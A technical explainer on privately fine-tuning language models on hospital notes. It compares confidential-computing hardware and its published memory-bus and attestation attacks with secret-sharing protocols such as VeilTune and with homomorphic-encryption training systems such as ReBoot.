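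Disabling the counters doesn't stop measurements made outside the GPU, such as the memory timings in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) warns that side channels found on earlier GPUs may also work on the H100. The survey didn't test this prediction because NVIDIA's software for the confidential mode was still incomplete when it appeared.

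### Attacks on the memory bus

The memory bus is the wiring between the processor and its memory modules. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt the data on it but not the addresses. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone with physical access could read detailed memory access patterns from those addresses. Such attacks seemed to need about $170,000 of equipment, which made them easy to dismiss.

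Three attacks published in 2025 were far cheaper. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it affects | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access and a board costing under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
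| WireTap | Physical access and under $1,000 of second-hand electronics | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, control of the operating system kernel, and under $1,000 of equipment | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

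Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. KU Leuven says that data center maintenance staff, for example, could carry out the attack, and that it leaves no trace. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects all systems with DDR4 memory, particularly confidential workloads in public clouds. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, its interposer is passive, so it only listens.

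The WireTap team later developed TEE.fail, which matters most for current servers because they use DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, describe it as the first attack of this kind on server-grade DDR5 memory. Their Intel target was a fifth-generation Xeon, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker must control the kernel. That requirement would stop a technician with only physical access, but not the cloud company, which already controls the kernel.

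WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory bus can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from SGX on older personal computers. Intel made the change to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

The interposers fit between the main processor and its memory, so they don't reach the memory inside a GPU's package. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 leaves that memory unencrypted and that NVIDIA's next generation encrypts it. But the hospital's notes and the key that decrypts them pass through the main processor's memory.

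### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attacker who reads one server's memory gets the data on that server, but one who steals its attestation key can make other machines look protected, because the key signs the reports that customers rely on.

A dishonest provider could buy one server, extract its signing key, and run the hospital's job on an ordinary machine. It could then use the key to sign a report falsely identifying that machine as a genuine TDX virtual machine running the approved software. The hospital's key broker would find a valid signature from an up-to-date Intel processor and release the data key, which would let the provider read the notes. The stolen key could come from a processor in any country, so the hospital is relying on the physical security of every processor whose signature its broker accepts.

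Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on real software. They extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and used it to forge TDX reports. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. An attacker can therefore fool both the hospital's processor check and its GPU check without breaking into a GPU.

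### Replies and patches

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the bus attacks. Intel (2025) called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope and said it wouldn't issue a CVE (a public vulnerability identifier). It added that an optional integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and the performance-core versions of Xeon 6, gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It took the same position on TEE.fail a few weeks later. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update (a patch to the processor's built-in instructions) can change the memory encryption on existing processors.

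This position is consistent with what the companies had published earlier. It is less consistent with how providers sell the technology, often as a way to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain systems that relied on TEEs for this purpose, with servers in the possession of unvetted people.

Intel and AMD leave it to programmers to defend against side channels. Intel's April notice, *TDXRay* (2026), says software inside the TEE can prevent the tokenizer attack by following Intel's guidance. AMD's May notice, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), describes the techniques as known and out of scope, and recommends avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. That advice is realistic for a short encryption routine, but much less so for a hospital using ordinary training software, most of which wasn't written that way. Hornetz and colleagues argue that the lasting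 solution has to come from the hardware. They suggest, for example, letting customers turn off the memory-management functions the attack exploits.

The companies do fix flaws in firmware, the low-level software that runs the TEE. For example, researchers had found that a malicious host could run a TDX virtual machine one instruction at a time, which makes side channels much easier to read. Intel's version 1.5.06 of the TDX module stopped all the known attacks of this type, but Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues then found new techniques, which they describe in *TDXploit*. Google's 2026 review of TDX 1.5 notes that two earlier reviews, one by Google and Intel and one by Microsoft and Intel, each found several vulnerabilities. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that in 2025 Google disclosed a weak check on AMD's microcode signatures, which let an attacker load malicious microcode under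 SEV-SNP.

### Questions for a provider

A hospital can ask where the servers are, who can open them, and how the provider would find out if someone opened one. It should also ask for proof that the processor signing the attestation belongs to that provider. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Some blockchain systems have begun to check that a machine is in a known data center, or to accept only processors on an approved list. An approved list is stricter, and a hospital that rents a few servers for a few weeks could probably maintain one.

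The hospital should find out which versions of the TDX module, processor microcode and GPU firmware the servers run, and how soon the provider installs updates. The key broker's policy should set minimum versions so that servers the provider hasn't updated yet don't receive the data key. The provider should also say whether it has turned on Intel's integrity mode on processors that support it.

Neither of Intel's 2025 notices mentions revoking stolen attestation keys, so the hospital should also ask who decides that a leaked key is no longer valid, how quickly the verification service rejects it, and whether the broker checks for revocation each time it releases data. Revocation works only after someone discovers the theft, and an attacker who extracts a key from their own server has no reason to report it.

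## Training on secret-shared data

Protected hardware hides a hospital's notes from the cloud company only if the chips work as designed and nobody has extracted their keys. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) needs no special hardware. In its most common form, the hospital splits every number in its data into two random-looking pieces and sends them to two separate companies. The companies train a model on the pieces, and neither can read the notes unless the two companies combine their pieces. But they must exchange so many messages that training takes hours even for a few dozen short sentences.

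### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

Additive secret sharing splits a number into shares that add up to it. As in secure aggregation, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, usually 2⁶⁴ because processors already wrap around there. With a limit of 100, the hospital could split 3 into 62 and 41, since 62 + 41 = 103, which wraps around to 3. The hospital picks the first share at random, so neither share alone reveals anything about the original number.

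Suppose the hospital also splits 4 into 15 and 89. To add the two secrets, each company adds its own shares. The first gets 77. The second adds 41 and 89 and gets 130, which wraps around to 30. Together, 77 and 30 are shares of 7, and the companies exchanged no messages. Multiplying by a public number needs no messages either, because each company can multiply its own share. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob et al., 2026) uses this to multiply secret data by whole matrices of public weights without any communication. Anyone fine-tuning an openly available model can use the same shortcut.

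Multiplying two secrets is harder because some terms of the product need a share from both companies. For 3 × 4, these terms are 62 × 89 and 41 × 15. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A third party called the dealer prepares the triple in advance and gives each company one share of each number.

Suppose the triple is (5, 7, 35). The companies compute shares of 3 − 5 and 4 − 7, exchange them, and learn that the differences are −2 and −3. Exchanging shares to make a value readable is called opening it. Neither company knows 5 or 7, so the differences reveal nothing about 3 or 4. With d = x − a and e = y − b, the product is

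x · y = c + d · b + e · a + d · e

35 + (−2)(7) + (−3)(5) + (−2)(−3) = 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12

Both companies know d and e, so each can work out its share of the answer alone. If the dealer split 5 into 20 and 85, 7 into 50 and 57, and 35 into 90 and 45, the first company ends up with 36 and the second with 76. These add up to 112, which wraps around to 12. The companies need a new triple for every multiplication, because masking two secrets with the same 5 would reveal the difference between them.

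### Rounding and comparing

Neural networks use fractions, but shares are whole numbers. Most systems therefore multiply every value by 2¹⁶ and round, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. Multiplying two such values gives a result that is 2¹⁶ times too large, so the companies have to divide it by 2¹⁶, a step called truncation.

Mohassel and Zhang (2017) showed in *SecureML* that each company can truncate its own share without sending anything. Suppose the limit is 10,000 and the companies hold 250 as shares of 6,000 and 4,250. To divide 250 by 10, the first company divides its share by 10 and gets 600. The second takes the negative of its share, which is 10,000 − 4,250 = 5,750, divides that by 10 to get 575, and switches the sign back to get −575. The two results add up to 25.

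With shares of 100 and 150, the first company gets 10 and the second gets −985, for a total of −975. This failure happens only when the first share is smaller than the secret, so larger values fail more often. For real systems with a limit of 2⁶⁴, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, estimate the probability for a product of size x as

|x| · 2⁻³¹

Truncating a product of size 1 fails about once in two billion times, and truncating a product of size 1,000 fails about once in two million. A failed truncation gives a result that is off by about four billion. A training step truncates millions of values, so some steps will contain a failure.

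Exact truncation avoids the problem but adds communication to every product. Other systems change when or how they truncate. *Panther* (2025), a four-party system for training networks on graph data, truncates values before multiplying them. *NOMAI* (2026), a federated learning system, uses a number format with a spare bit, so it can do several multiplications before truncating once.

Comparisons are the other slow operation. Pentyala and colleagues give an example in which numbers wrap around at 256, so −5 is stored as 251. A company that holds the share 201 can't tell whether the secret is 5 or −5, because the other share could be 60 or 50. But a ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so computing it requires the sign. The traditional method converts the shares into individual bits and runs a circuit on them, which requires the companies to exchange messages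 at many stages.

Function secret sharing moves much of this work to the dealer. The dealer splits the comparison into two keys, and each company applies its key to a masked value that both can see. Their results are shares of the answer. In Pentyala and colleagues' drug-prediction model, about 2.6 million multiplications and additions per prediction needed no communication, while 12,624 comparisons caused almost all the traffic.

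### Why training is harder than prediction

The backward pass must compute the derivative of every nonlinear function in the forward pass. The optimizer then adds divisions and square roots, which are slow to compute on shares. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) measured training in MPC for RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers, on texts of 512 tokens. One step of training the whole model took more than ten minutes and 970 GB of traffic, and the backward pass and optimizer took 73% of the time.

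Training fewer parameters doesn't necessarily make each step faster. *SecP-Tuning* also tested prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a few extra vectors placed before the text. Each step took longer than a step of training the whole model, because the backward pass still has to go through every layer and the extra vectors make the text longer.

Training also produces more extreme numbers than prediction does. A standard MPC routine for the inverse square root is accurate for inputs between about 0.1 and 100. Xie and colleagues found that almost all of Adam's squared-gradient averages were below 0.1, while some values inside the network's layers were well over 100.

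A single truncation failure during training can ruin the rest of the run, because the rounding error enters Adam's running averages and distorts later updates. The same failure would spoil only one answer during prediction.

### From SecureML to Piranha

SecureML was the first system to train a neural network privately in this way. Two servers that don't collude hold shares of the data owners' examples. Mohassel and Zhang trained a three-layer network with 266 neurons on 60,000 examples in 21,000 seconds. The online phase, the part that needs the actual data, took only 653 of those seconds. The servers spent the rest preparing triples, which they made themselves instead of relying on a dealer. Many later papers report only the online phase, so their times can leave out most of the total.

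*FALCON* (2020) added a third server and protects the data even if one of the three is malicious. It was the first such system to measure performance on large image networks such as AlexNet and VGG16. *CrypTen* (2021) made MPC easier to use by imitating ordinary machine learning software, including its automatic gradient computation. Its main benchmarks were for prediction, but researchers have since built training systems on it. *Piranha* (2022) runs several MPC protocols on GPUs. It trained VGG16, which has over 100 million parameters, on small images in less than a day and a half.

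Companies use these tools too. *HawkEye* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ant Group uses its SecretFlow framework to tailor insurance policies to customers, but that communication still seriously limits practical use. The traffic is predictable, however, because a secure program has to perform the same operations whatever the data are. HawkEye can therefore calculate a model's traffic before anyone runs it.

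The published results are difficult to check. In *SoK*, a 2024 study in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Khan, Budzys and colleagues tried to reproduce 23 methods that train on encrypted or secret-shared data and succeeded with four. Only 8 of 15 MPC systems had public code, and some of that code lacked usable documentation.

Some of the code that did run gave different results. The AriaNN system reached 89.36% accuracy with one image network, against 99.2% in its paper. Falcon's code reported 3,347 MB of traffic for one party, more than the 1,800 MB recorded for the whole protocol. However, Khan and colleagues had no GPUs and ran their tests on a local system. Most of the 19 failures are therefore evidence of missing code and equipment, not of errors in the original results.

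### Fine-tuning a language model on shares

In *SecP-Tuning*, two servers hold shares of a private model and of the data owner's text, and they run the forward pass but no backward pass. They return shares of the output to the data owner, who combines them, computes the error locally, and uses it to choose the next prompt to try. The servers also replace softmax, the function a transformer uses to set how much weight each token gives to the others, with an approximation that takes less work to compute.

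On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, this took 8.8 hours and 14.2 TB of traffic, compared with 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB for training the whole model in MPC.

*PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies secret sharing to federated learning, assuming a coordinator that wants to keep its fine-tuned parameters secret from the participants. Under secure aggregation, each hospital receives the model and trains on its own machine at full speed. In PriFFT, the coordinator and each hospital train together on shares of the hospital's examples and the coordinator's trainable parameters, so the hospital never sees those parameters and the coordinator never sees the hospital's update. Function secret sharing made this 2.23 times as fast as an implementation built on ABY2, an earlier two-party framework, with about a quarter of the traffic. But each hospital still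 has to run MPC for its whole share of the training.

### Copying an adapter from opened values

Suppose a company has a valuable LoRA adapter for medical text, and a hospital has labeled notes that could improve it. The company shouldn't see the notes and the hospital shouldn't see the adapter. Xie and colleagues found that several protocols for this situation protect the notes but not the adapter.

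These protocols reveal some intermediate results to the data owner at every step. The data owner also knows the public base model, the adapter's shape and its own inputs, so it can create a second adapter of the same shape and adjust it until the results match. The published security proofs don't rule this out, because they allow the protocol to reveal those results.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack using values opened in a single training step of 32 examples. Under SAP, a protocol that opens hidden representations (activations), the copied adapter gave the same answer as the real one on 99.2% of SST-2 test sentences. A model that the data owner trained on its own examples, without any protocol, agreed with the real one on 90.6%.

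Two other protocols, PrivTuner and *SecP-Tuning*, reveal only the scores for each possible answer. An attacker who used only its training examples gained little from these scores, but did much better after adding 512 public sentences to the batch, which the protocols allow. On SST-2, its copies then agreed with the real adapter 97.8% of the time for PrivTuner and 94.3% for *SecP-Tuning*. The attacker's advantage was larger on RTE, a harder task about whether one sentence follows from another. The copies agreed with the real adapter 83 to 93% of the time on that task, compared with about 72% for a model trained without the protocol.

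The *SecP-Tuning* result applies to a variant of the published design. In the original design, the data owner chooses the prompts and keeps the final one, so the provider has no adapter to protect. Xie and colleagues replaced the prompt with a provider's adapter so that they could compare the three protocols.

### How VeilTune trains an adapter

VeilTune keeps everything that depends on the adapter in shares throughout training. Xie and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-large, with a small adapter on the last eight of its 24 layers. The first 16 layers are public and contain no adapter, so the data owner runs them alone on unprotected text. The data owner then splits the resulting activations and the labels into shares, and the provider splits its adapter. Together they run the remaining layers, the backward pass and the Adam update on shares. When training ends, they reveal the adapter only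 to the provider.

Xie and colleagues call VeilTune the first protocol to run the whole backward pass for a pretrained language model in MPC. They don't mention PriFFT, which also trains on shared values. VeilTune uses three techniques to make the backward pass efficient and accurate in MPC.

**Token packing** avoids computation on padding. Training software normally pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest one, so texts of 5, 9 and 20 tokens take up 60 positions. VeilTune joins them into one sequence of 34 and computes attention only within each text. The classifier also reads just one position, so the last layer computes its output only there. Without packing, the part of a training step before the optimizer runs would need 42.0 GB of traffic instead of 22.6 GB.

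**Training-aware operators** replace the standard approximations of nonlinear functions. To find an inverse square root, VeilTune first scales the input by a power of two so that it falls between ½ and 1. For example, 48 is 0.75 × 2⁶, so

1/√48 = (1/√0.75) / 2³ ≈ 1.155 / 8 ≈ 0.144

A short approximation that works well between ½ and 1 therefore covers every input that training produces. VeilTune similarly approximates the activation function GELU with a polynomial for inputs between −4 and 4, and with a ReLU outside that range, where GELU and ReLU are almost identical. The error in the gradient was hundreds of millions of times as large as the gradient itself with the standard routines, and 0.54% of the gradient with VeilTune's.

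**Oblivious step skipping** handles truncation failures. VeilTune uses the cheap local truncation and accepts that it will sometimes fail. A failed step usually produces gradient entries around ten million, while normal entries are around one or smaller. The parties check on shares whether any entry exceeds 10, and the answer is a secret bit o, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. They then update every stored value with

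new value = old value + o · (proposed value − old value)

If the old value is 2.0 and the proposed value is 2.3, the result is 2.3 when o is 1 and 2.0 when o is 0. Neither party learns which steps the protocol skipped. In a run on RTE with 38 corrupted steps, accuracy was 65.7% with skipping and 52.7%, close to guessing, without it.

VeilTune also has to prevent small numbers from rounding to zero. On SST-2, 91% of Adam's squared-gradient averages were too small for the number format to represent. VeilTune multiplies the gradient by 2¹³ before the Adam update, which makes its square 2²⁶ times as large. Adam divides the gradient average by the square root of the squared-gradient average, so the scaling cancels out.

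### Accuracy and cost

Xie and colleagues trained on 16 examples per class, in batches of 32, for 150 steps (100 on RTE). The fast network carried 3 gigabits per second and the slow one 200 megabits per second. Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than when the same adapter was trained normally.

| Task | Average tokens per text | Steps skipped | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, VeilTune | Run on fast network | Run on slow network | Traffic per party |
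|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | About 10% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 2.5 hours | 27.7 hours | 3.9 TB |
| AG News | 56 | About 40% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 6.1 hours | 68.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| RTE | 68 | About 40% | 66.5% | 65.0% | 6.5 hours | 68.4 hours | 11.4 TB |
| Yelp | 100 | About half | 92.0% | 90.3% | 11.8 hours | 126.2 hours | 20.5 TB |

VeilTune was 5.3 points more accurate than *SecP-Tuning* on average, mostly because of RTE. *SecP-Tuning* did better on SST-2, with 88.1%.

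The 2.5 hours for SST-2 are 26 times shorter than the 65.9 hours that *SecP-Tuning* reports for training the whole model in MPC. Most of this difference probably comes from taking fewer steps. *SecP-Tuning* stopped a run only after 1,000 steps without improvement, so the 65.9-hour run had at least 1,000 steps and averaged at most 237 seconds per step. A VeilTune step takes about 60 seconds, so it is at most four times as fast. Xie and colleagues also chose the learning rate using unprotected training. A real provider and data owner would need public data for this, or would have to do several protected runs.

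The published times cover only the online phase. Preparing the random numbers for SST-2 adds 6.8 GB to the 25.9 GB of online traffic in each step. Preparation would take more computation and communication if the parties generated these numbers themselves, as in SecureML, instead of using a dealer.

On the slow network, a step takes 664 seconds instead of 60. The parties exchange about 1,200 rounds of messages before the optimizer starts, and at 40 milliseconds per round, the delay adds at most 48 seconds. Most of the time is therefore spent moving data, so increasing bandwidth would help much more than placing the parties closer together.

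These runs are much smaller than a hospital would need. The SST-2 run used 32 sentences, or roughly 550 tokens. At the Yelp run's speed per token, one pass over 1,000 notes of 2,048 tokens would take about 50 hours on the fast network. The real time would be longer, because the time softmax takes grows with the square of a text's length and the hospitals' Llama model is much larger than RoBERTa-large.

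Skipped steps might be a bigger obstacle than time. Yelp's batches contain about 3,200 tokens, and about half of them fail. If each token is equally likely to cause a failure, the SST-2 batches should fail about 11% of the time, close to the 10% that Xie and colleagues observed. But a batch of 32 notes with 2,048 tokens each contains about 20 times as many tokens as a Yelp batch, so fewer than one step in a million would succeed. The hospital would have to use much smaller batches or accept the overhead of exact truncation.

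### What the parties must trust and what they learn

When a hospital sends shares to two outside companies, its data are safe only if the companies don't combine them. In VeilTune, the two parties are the data owner and the provider, and neither has a reason to help the other learn its secret. Both still depend on the dealer not to reveal the masks. In the example of 3 times 4, both parties see the difference −2. If the dealer tells one of them that the mask was 5, that party can add the two numbers and recover the 3. A dealer who colludes with the provider could therefore expose the data owner's activations and labels, and one who colludes with the data owner could expose the adapter.

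VeilTune also assumes that both parties are honest-but-curious. With additive sharing, a party can add 1 to its share, which adds 1 to the secret without the other party noticing. A malicious provider could use such changes to corrupt the training or perhaps to make the final adapter reveal more about the notes. Systems such as *FALCON* include checks against this, but they need a third party and more computation.

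Even if everyone follows the protocol, both parties learn the length of every text, the position that the classifier reads, and the training settings. Lengths seem harmless for film reviews, but an unusually long note might indicate a complicated case. The hospital can hide the lengths by padding every note to the same length, but this gives up the efficiency gained from token packing.

The provider also receives the finished adapter, which may reveal something about the notes. Xie and colleagues leave attacks on the adapter and side channels out of scope.

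## Training on encrypted data

Secret sharing protects the hospital's notes only while the companies holding the shares don't combine them. Homomorphic encryption (HE), which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it, needs only one outside company. The hospital encrypts its notes and keeps the decryption key, and the company trains a model on ciphertexts it can't read. This takes so much computation that in one of the fastest published runs, a GPU needed 49 minutes to train a network with 6,832 parameters.

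### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

A toy scheme shows how arithmetic on ciphertexts can work. Suppose the hospital's secret key is 10,007. To encrypt 3, it multiplies 3 by a scale of 10, adds a small random error (here 1), and adds a random multiple of the key, such as 52 × 10,007:

30 + 1 + 520,364 = 520,395

In the same way, 4 becomes 810,606 after the hospital adds an error of −1 and 81 × 10,007 to the scaled value. To decrypt, the hospital divides by the key, keeps the remainder and removes the scale.

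The company adds the two ciphertexts and gets 1,331,001. The remainder is 70, which the hospital divides by the scale of 10 to get 7. If the company multiplies the ciphertexts instead, the remainder is 31 × 39 = 1,209. Both factors had a scale of 10, so the hospital divides by 100 and gets 12.09, which is 12 plus a small error.

One more multiplication makes the decrypted answer wrong. If the company multiplies the result by an encrypted 5 (50 plus an error of 1), the remainder should be 61,659. That is larger than the key, and a remainder can't be, so the hospital gets 1,617 and reads 1.6 instead of 60.

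Real schemes replace these single numbers with polynomials that have tens of thousands of coefficients, but they also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Most recent systems for neural networks use CKKS, a scheme from 2017 designed for approximate arithmetic on fractions. A CKKS ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels, and each multiplication uses one up, though additions use none.

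### Restoring the levels

One training step can use up all the levels, and the next step has to start from its results. Bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced in 2009, solves this problem. The company runs the decryption procedure as a computation on encrypted data, using keys that the hospital publishes. This produces a new ciphertext of the same value with its levels restored, and the company never sees the value.

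Bootstrapping is slow. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports 60 milliseconds for one bootstrapping on a GPU, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for multiplying two ciphertexts. Bootstrapping in CKKS also leaves the accumulated errors in place, so a long training run has to tolerate them.

The alternative to bootstrapping is to send the ciphertexts back to the hospital, which decrypts them and encrypts them again, but then the hospital has to take part in every training step. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, timed a small network trained this way. The server's computation took 0.17 seconds per step on a GPU, while the whole step, including the data owner's work and the transfers, took 9 seconds.

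### Polynomials in place of activation functions

Additions and multiplications can compute only polynomials, but a ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative, so an encrypted network needs a substitute. One option is z² + z, which uses a single multiplication. Its values can differ considerably from those of a ReLU. For z = −3, a ReLU gives 0 and the polynomial gives 6. The network therefore has to be trained with the polynomial from the start.

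Squaring also makes large values much larger. When Mihara trained a network with squaring as the activation on a small breast cancer dataset, without encryption, all ten runs diverged with one common method of scaling the inputs.

Closer approximations need more multiplications and work only within a fixed range. Rho and colleagues approximate the ReLU between −50 and 50, and they penalized values outside the allowed ranges at the end of pretraining so that the model would learn to avoid them. They also replaced softmax, which requires division and finding a maximum, with a function that needs only the exponential of a negative number:

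eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2¹⁴)^(2¹⁴)

The server can compute this with one division by a known constant, one addition and 14 squarings. The replacement took 1.44 seconds to compute one layer's attention scores, compared with 8.99 seconds for softmax.

### How ReBoot shortens the chain

In 2019, Nandakumar and colleagues trained a small network on encrypted 8-by-8 images of handwritten digits, using an encryption scheme that works on whole numbers. They reported 96% accuracy. However, Pirillo and Colombo (2025) state in *ReBoot* that the scheme's security was far below 80 bits. An attack on a scheme with 80 bits of security takes about 2⁸⁰ operations, and the usual standard today is 128 bits.

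ReBoot uses CKKS to train networks with several layers without help from the data owner. In ordinary training, the first layer's update comes at the end of a chain of multiplications that runs through the whole network and back. ReBoot instead trains each layer on a local error. It attaches a small classifier to each hidden layer to predict the answer directly from that layer's output, then adjusts the layer and the classifier using only that classifier's error.

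With one hidden layer, the chain has 8 multiplications: 2 to compute the layer's output, 2 for the classifier, and 4 for the backward pass and the update. With three hidden layers it has 13, compared with 16 for ordinary training by the paper's formula. This difference of 3 multiplications would grow to 22 with ten hidden layers. The chain still gets longer as the network gets deeper, because the forward pass goes through every layer.

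| Network | Neurons in hidden layers | Levels for training | Levels for bootstrapping | Time per training iteration | Peak memory | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eMLP-1 | 32 | 8 | 16 | 190 seconds | 76 GB | 94.61% |
| eMLP-2 | 64 and 32 | 11 | 16 | 630 seconds | 181 GB | 96.39% |
| eMLP-3 | 128, 64 and 32 | 13 | 16 | Only in a chart | 214 GB | 96.77% |

Bootstrapping uses 16 of the 29 levels even in the largest network, and it takes up to 86% of the time for a training iteration.

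### Packing many values into one ciphertext

A CKKS ciphertext can hold thousands of values, such as 32,768 at the settings ReBoot uses for its smallest network. One operation on the ciphertext acts on all of them at once. The server can also rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every value by a chosen number of places.

Suppose a layer has inputs 5 and 6 and two neurons. The first neuron's weights are 1 and 3, and the second's are 2 and 4. ReBoot packs the inputs as (5, 5, 6, 6) and the weights as (1, 2, 3, 4). Multiplying these slot by slot gives (5, 10, 18, 24). Rotating the result by two places gives (18, 24, 5, 10), and adding the rotated and unrotated vectors gives (23, 34, 23, 34). The first two entries are the neurons' outputs, and the server has multiplied ciphertexts only once.

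Each layer's outputs are arranged differently from its inputs. ReBoot therefore alternates between two kinds of layers, each of which accepts the arrangement that the other produces, so the server uses no levels to rearrange values. As a result, the time per iteration barely depends on the width of the layers until the ciphertext is full. Computing on a larger ciphertext is much slower, which explains most of the jump from 190 to 630 seconds.

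Ciphertexts are large even with packing. The trained eMLP-1 occupies 52 MB, although its roughly 6,600 weights would take about 26 KB as ordinary 32-bit numbers. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), which covers inference, describes memory as a major bottleneck in most encrypted networks, partly because the keys for rotation and bootstrapping are large.

### What ReBoot's accuracy figures measure

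The accuracies in the table come from training without encryption. Pirillo and Colombo trained eMLP-1 with and without encryption on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, which they had shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The two accuracy curves matched over three runs. Because encrypted training was slow, they ran the later accuracy experiments, including the one that reached 96.77%, on unencrypted data with the same algorithm.

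This shortcut is reasonable for eMLP-1 but less certain for the deeper networks, where different encryption settings and longer chains of multiplications could make errors build up differently.

Mihara ran ReBoot's published code on a desktop processor. One pass over 1,008 images took an hour and gave 75% accuracy. At that speed, one pass over all 60,000 training images would take about two and a half days. Mihara's unencrypted runs of the smallest network reached about 95% accuracy after 50 passes, which would take roughly four months with encryption.

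Mihara also estimated the security of ReBoot's published settings at about 122 bits, slightly below the 128 that Pirillo and Colombo aimed for. The attacks behind this estimate need an impossible amount of memory, so the shortfall matters little in practice. But it makes speed comparisons with more secure systems somewhat unfair, because weaker settings can be faster.

### Encrypted training on a GPU

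Mihara's own system runs all ciphertext arithmetic, including bootstrapping, on the GPU. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, it made ten passes over 4,800 of the reduced MNIST images in 2,967 seconds. It reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for the same training without encryption. Both figures are lower than ReBoot's, mainly because the training set was much smaller.

The GPU took about five minutes to run the first 100 updates, while a processor running the same program took four hours. The two produced identical parameters. Bootstrapping still accounted for 70% of the time per update on the GPU.

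Small changes in the number of levels used can greatly change the training time. Mihara's program handles images in groups of 64, but one run used batches of 48 to match ReBoot. The server therefore had to mask the 16 empty places, which can use an extra level. On the processor, that run took 41 hours and 4,000 bootstraps. A run with batches of 64 took 20 hours and 1,500 bootstraps, and was just as accurate.

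### Fine-tuning language models

A language model is far too large to train entirely under encryption, so researchers encrypt only part of the work. HETAL (2023) trains only the final classification layer of a pretrained model. Rho and colleagues train small LoRA adapters and leave the pretrained weights unencrypted, since the server already has access to them. Only the adapter weights need encryption, because they depend on the client's data. Multiplying encrypted data by unencrypted weights was 4.6 times as fast as multiplying it by encrypted weights of the same size.

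The model has two transformer layers and takes 128 tokens at a time. On a GPU, one training step took 424 seconds when training every weight with the original softmax, and 61 seconds when training adapters with the softmax replacement. The optimizer's part of that time fell from 253 seconds to 10, because it computes an inverse square root for every parameter it updates and adapters have far fewer parameters.

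With eight GPUs, one pass over the SST-2 film-review sentences took 130 hours. Accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 89.9% for full fine-tuning without encryption. About half of that gap came from changes to the model, since the unencrypted version with adapters and the softmax replacement scored 85.7%. The unencrypted scores are the best of ten runs, so they slightly overstate typical accuracy.

The hospitals' job is much larger. If one hospital cut 1,000 notes of 2,048 tokens each into 128-token pieces, a single pass over them would take about 270 GPU-hours at 61 seconds per piece. That estimate is for the two-layer model. Llama-3.1-8B would take longer because it has 32 layers, each much wider.

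In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, by keeping the data owner involved. Remote machines do most of the computation that uses the base model's weights, working on encrypted data, while the data owner directs the training without needing an expensive GPU. A data owner such as a hospital would have to stay connected throughout the run.

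### Homomorphic encryption compared with MPC

Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, ran inference, not training, with HE and two kinds of two-party MPC on the same hardware, and calculated the network delays for MPC. The table gives their results for BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model, on 128-token texts. The MPC times include the preparation phase.

| Measurement | HE | MPC with conversion to bits | MPC with function secret sharing |
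|---|---|---|---|
| One text, typical local network | 4.0 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
| One text, slow long-distance network | 4.0 seconds | 33 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Texts per second, slow network, batches of 128 for MPC | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| GPU memory | 18.6 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.4 GB |

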